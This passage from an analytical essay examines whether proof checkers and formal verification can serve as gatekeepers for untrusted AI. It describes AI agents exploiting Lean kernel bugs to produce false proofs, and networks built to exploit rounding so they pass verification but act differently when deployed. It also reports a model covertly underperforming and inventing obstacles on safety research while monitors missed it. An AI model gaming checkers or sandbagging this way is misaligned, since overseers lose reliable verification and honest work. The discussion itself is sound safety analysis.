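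In July 2026 Lean (2026) announced a repair to its kernel, the small program that makes the final check on whether a proof in the Lean language is valid. A flaw had allowed the kernel to accept a proof of a contradiction, from which every other statement follows. According to the developers' account, quoted by the online commenter skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because the kernel failed to check one part of a definition. A week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it because of an unrelated bug. The developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the report.

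Lean repaired more flaws in August. Release notes from Lean (2026) describe one that a researcher at OpenAI found with the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then used the flaw to produce two different false proofs. Nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on another of the August flaws.

These cases weaken Dalrymple's argument for letting untrusted AI systems write certificates. The argument holds only if the checker has no flaw that the AI system can find, and AI systems have now found several such flaws. A second checker helps, but the Collatz file shows that one proof can exploit a separate bug in each checker.

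A flaw in the proof checker is still easier to manage than a faulty world model. A checker is a fairly small program, and many people use it, so a repair protects all of them. A gatekeeper could also accept only proofs in a simpler logic, which leaves fewer places for mistakes. The seL4 developers think an error in their prover is very unlikely and advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other assumptions instead. This is good advice when honest engineers write the proofs, because they would hit a flaw only by accident, but an AI system trying to get its certificate accepted might search for one.

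Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains how a short "proof" of the theorem in Lean relied on a false assumption. Lean lets a user settle some questions by running compiled code, on the assumption that the code agrees with the logical definitions. That assumption was false for one operation on text. When the operation was used to extract a single character at an impossibly distant position, the definition returned an empty text, but the compiled code returned the entire original. Together these results imply that an empty text is not empty, and any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's theorem.

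Lean's kernel correctly derived the theorem from a false assumption. A command that lists a proof's assumptions showed the extra one, so a gatekeeper could reject this proof by allowing only a fixed list of assumptions. That list would not help the gatekeeper discover that a permitted assumption about brakes or electricity demand is false.

### Rounding in neural networks

Proofs about neural networks often assume that computers calculate with exact real numbers. But computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and they round after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations.

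Suppose part of a car's network computes

(100,000,000 + x) − 100,000,000,

and the car brakes if the result is above 0.5. For x = 1 the exact result is 1, so a verifier can prove that the car brakes. But the 32-bit floating-point numbers in this range are 8 apart. A chip that uses them rounds the sum back to 100,000,000, gets a final result of 0 and does not brake. If another chip did the subtraction first, it would get 1 and brake.

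*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used floating-point rounding errors to attack verified neural networks. One method constructed images that a network misclassified despite the verifier's guarantee. Another changed the network so that a verifier called CROWN produced incorrect results. The paper recommended either verifiers that model the deployed program's rounding or quantised networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

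A verifier can allow for its own rounding by tracking a range instead of a single number, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up so that the range is certain to contain the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that the range may still not contain the deployed network's result, because the network may run with a different precision or order of operations. In the example, a verifier that uses 64-bit numbers correctly calculates exactly 1, but the 32-bit chip computes a different result.

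Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour to match. Every verifier tested gave wrong results on these networks. Such a network could pass verification in the laboratory and behave differently in a car. Szász and colleagues also argue that verifying a network for the arithmetic used in deployment takes far more computation than verifying it for exact arithmetic.

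Rounding is much less of a threat when nobody has designed a network to exploit it. The 32-bit floating-point numbers near 35 are about 0.000004 apart, so rounding a distance in metres barely affects a car that stops 1.7 metres short of an obstacle. An engineer can add a small margin for ordinary rounding, but a network built to amplify rounding errors can overcome it.

Network size also limits what can be verified. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest round of an annual competition that compares tools by their speed and the size of network they can handle. The methods work best on small networks with simple requirements, such as that slight changes to an image do not change its label. Even Omohundro does not expect them to be practical for transformers, the networks behind current language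 models. A gatekeeper avoids this limit because it checks a large model's proposals rather than the model itself, but it still runs on a computer, so its arithmetic has to match the arithmetic in its proof.

### Whether this is the machine in the proof

Dickson argues that a buyer can check a proof but cannot tell whether it describes the machine they received. Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a proof that it can make only approved sequences. The manufacturer may have wired it differently, or someone may have added a back door. To find out, the buyer might have to take it apart and compare it with the full design, and sharing that design would create security risks. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet is in a worse position because they never see the machine.

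Ammann replies that cryptographic authentication can tie a certificate to a particular system and show that nobody has altered the system since. In a typical scheme, a secure chip computes a fingerprint of the software when the machine starts and signs it with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The user checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one in the certificate. If the operator has changed even one line of the program, the fingerprints differ.

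This answers much of the objection about remote software. The user doesn't have to visit the data centre, and the operator has to reveal only the fingerprint, not the code. Ammann adds that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact without revealing the data behind it, could keep more of the design secret. But the fingerprint has to belong to the program the proof covers. If the proof is about source code, the user also has to trust the compiler, unless a further proof covers the machine code, as it does for some versions of seL4.

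The signature also shows only which software a chip with the right key has loaded, not that the manufacturer built the chip correctly or that the synthesiser's valves follow the software's commands. Ammann accepts that users must be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. The sensors that Tegmark and Omohundro propose protect against later tampering but not against a back door built in at the factory.

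Dickson is probably right that machines with moving parts will need continuous inspection, since brakes wear out after they are certified. But the inspector has to check only what the proof assumes. This adds work to using the guarantee, but it is a decisive objection only where nobody can afford the inspections or the owner refuses access.

### What AI has done to the cost of proof

Verification used to require large amounts of skilled labour. In HACMS, the researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the small test vehicle's 100,000 lines of code. The engineers report that systems of this kind can now reach high assurance for less than traditional testing costs, mainly because they reuse a verified kernel and leave much of the other software unverified.

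In 2024 Dickson predicted that AI would give major help with verification against serious AI threats only once it reached superintelligence, if at all. Progress on proofs has been much faster than that suggests. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the proof in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, according to Trail of Bits.

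In October, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages. The company reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its staff directed dozens of agents, which finished the work in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

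These results remove labour as a general reason to think that large proofs are impractical. They do not refute Dickson's whole argument, because he had already accepted that AI would make proofs easier to find. They also make it easier to verify the code around a verified program. Fonseca and colleagues estimate that proofs about communication code would have prevented about half of the 11 bugs they found at the interface between the verified programs and their surroundings. The archive reader that crashed in the compression library is an equally obvious candidate for verification, and ARIA is betting on work of this kind in its turn to cybersecurity.

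Automating proofs can also make models more accurate. An engineer who has to write a proof by hand may assume that brakes act instantly and never overheat, because each extra detail makes the proof longer. If AI agents write the proof, the engineer can include the delay and the heating, though someone still has to measure both.

### Models and specifications have no such checker

Mathematics suits AI agents because a checker can verify each proof, so an agent can submit many failed attempts and learn from every rejection. A checker cannot verify that a world model matches reality. In the earlier grid example, it can confirm that 1,000 megawatts of supply covers 1,000 megawatts of demand, but finding out whether demand stays below that figure requires meter readings. Collecting enough of them may take several winters, and adding more agents would not shorten the wait.

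People also have less to check in a formal proof than in a world model of the same length. Nobody has to read the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, because the checker verifies them. A reader has to understand only the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of assumptions. In a world model, every line that affects the conclusion is an assumption. If AI agents wrote a model as long as the Fermat proof, people would have to audit all of it or accept parts they had not examined.

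AI can still help with the audit. Ammann expects it to suggest missing cases, search the scientific literature and produce examples that surprise the model's human authors. The errors that Axiom Math's agents exposed show that formalisation can uncover mistakes experts have missed. But it does this by revealing steps that do not follow, so it can miss a wrong measurement that is consistent with the rest of the model.

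An AI system might also do the work badly on purpose. OpenAI reported such behaviour in November 2026 in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen its model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. When the company then compared matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items if the task was framed as safety research and about 16 per cent if it was framed as research on making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the behaviour.

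Checking the certificates exposes an agent that put too little effort into a proof, because the proof is missing or fails, but it doesn't expose one that put too little effort into the grid model, which may look complete yet lack a limit such as the old transformer's. The framework sensibly has people audit the models for this reason, although the models are the hardest part to check.

OpenAI's experiment is only indirect evidence about this risk. It did not test models on writing world models, and it measured poor work, not deliberately planted errors. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and some of the tasks were ethically doubtful, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these would arguably have been right. A model asked to describe a power grid may have no such doubts. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning and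 OpenAI did not find its exact cause, so developers cannot yet predict which tasks would produce it.

Developers can depend less on an agent's effort if they test the specifications it writes. Fonseca and colleagues made random changes to IronFleet's program to see whether it would still satisfy its specification. Their tool needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function changed, to produce a program that still passed but no longer ignored duplicate requests. AI agents could run such tests on every new specification at little cost. However, this method finds only requirements that the program already meets and the specification omits. If both omit the transformer, the engineers have to learn about it from the grid itself.
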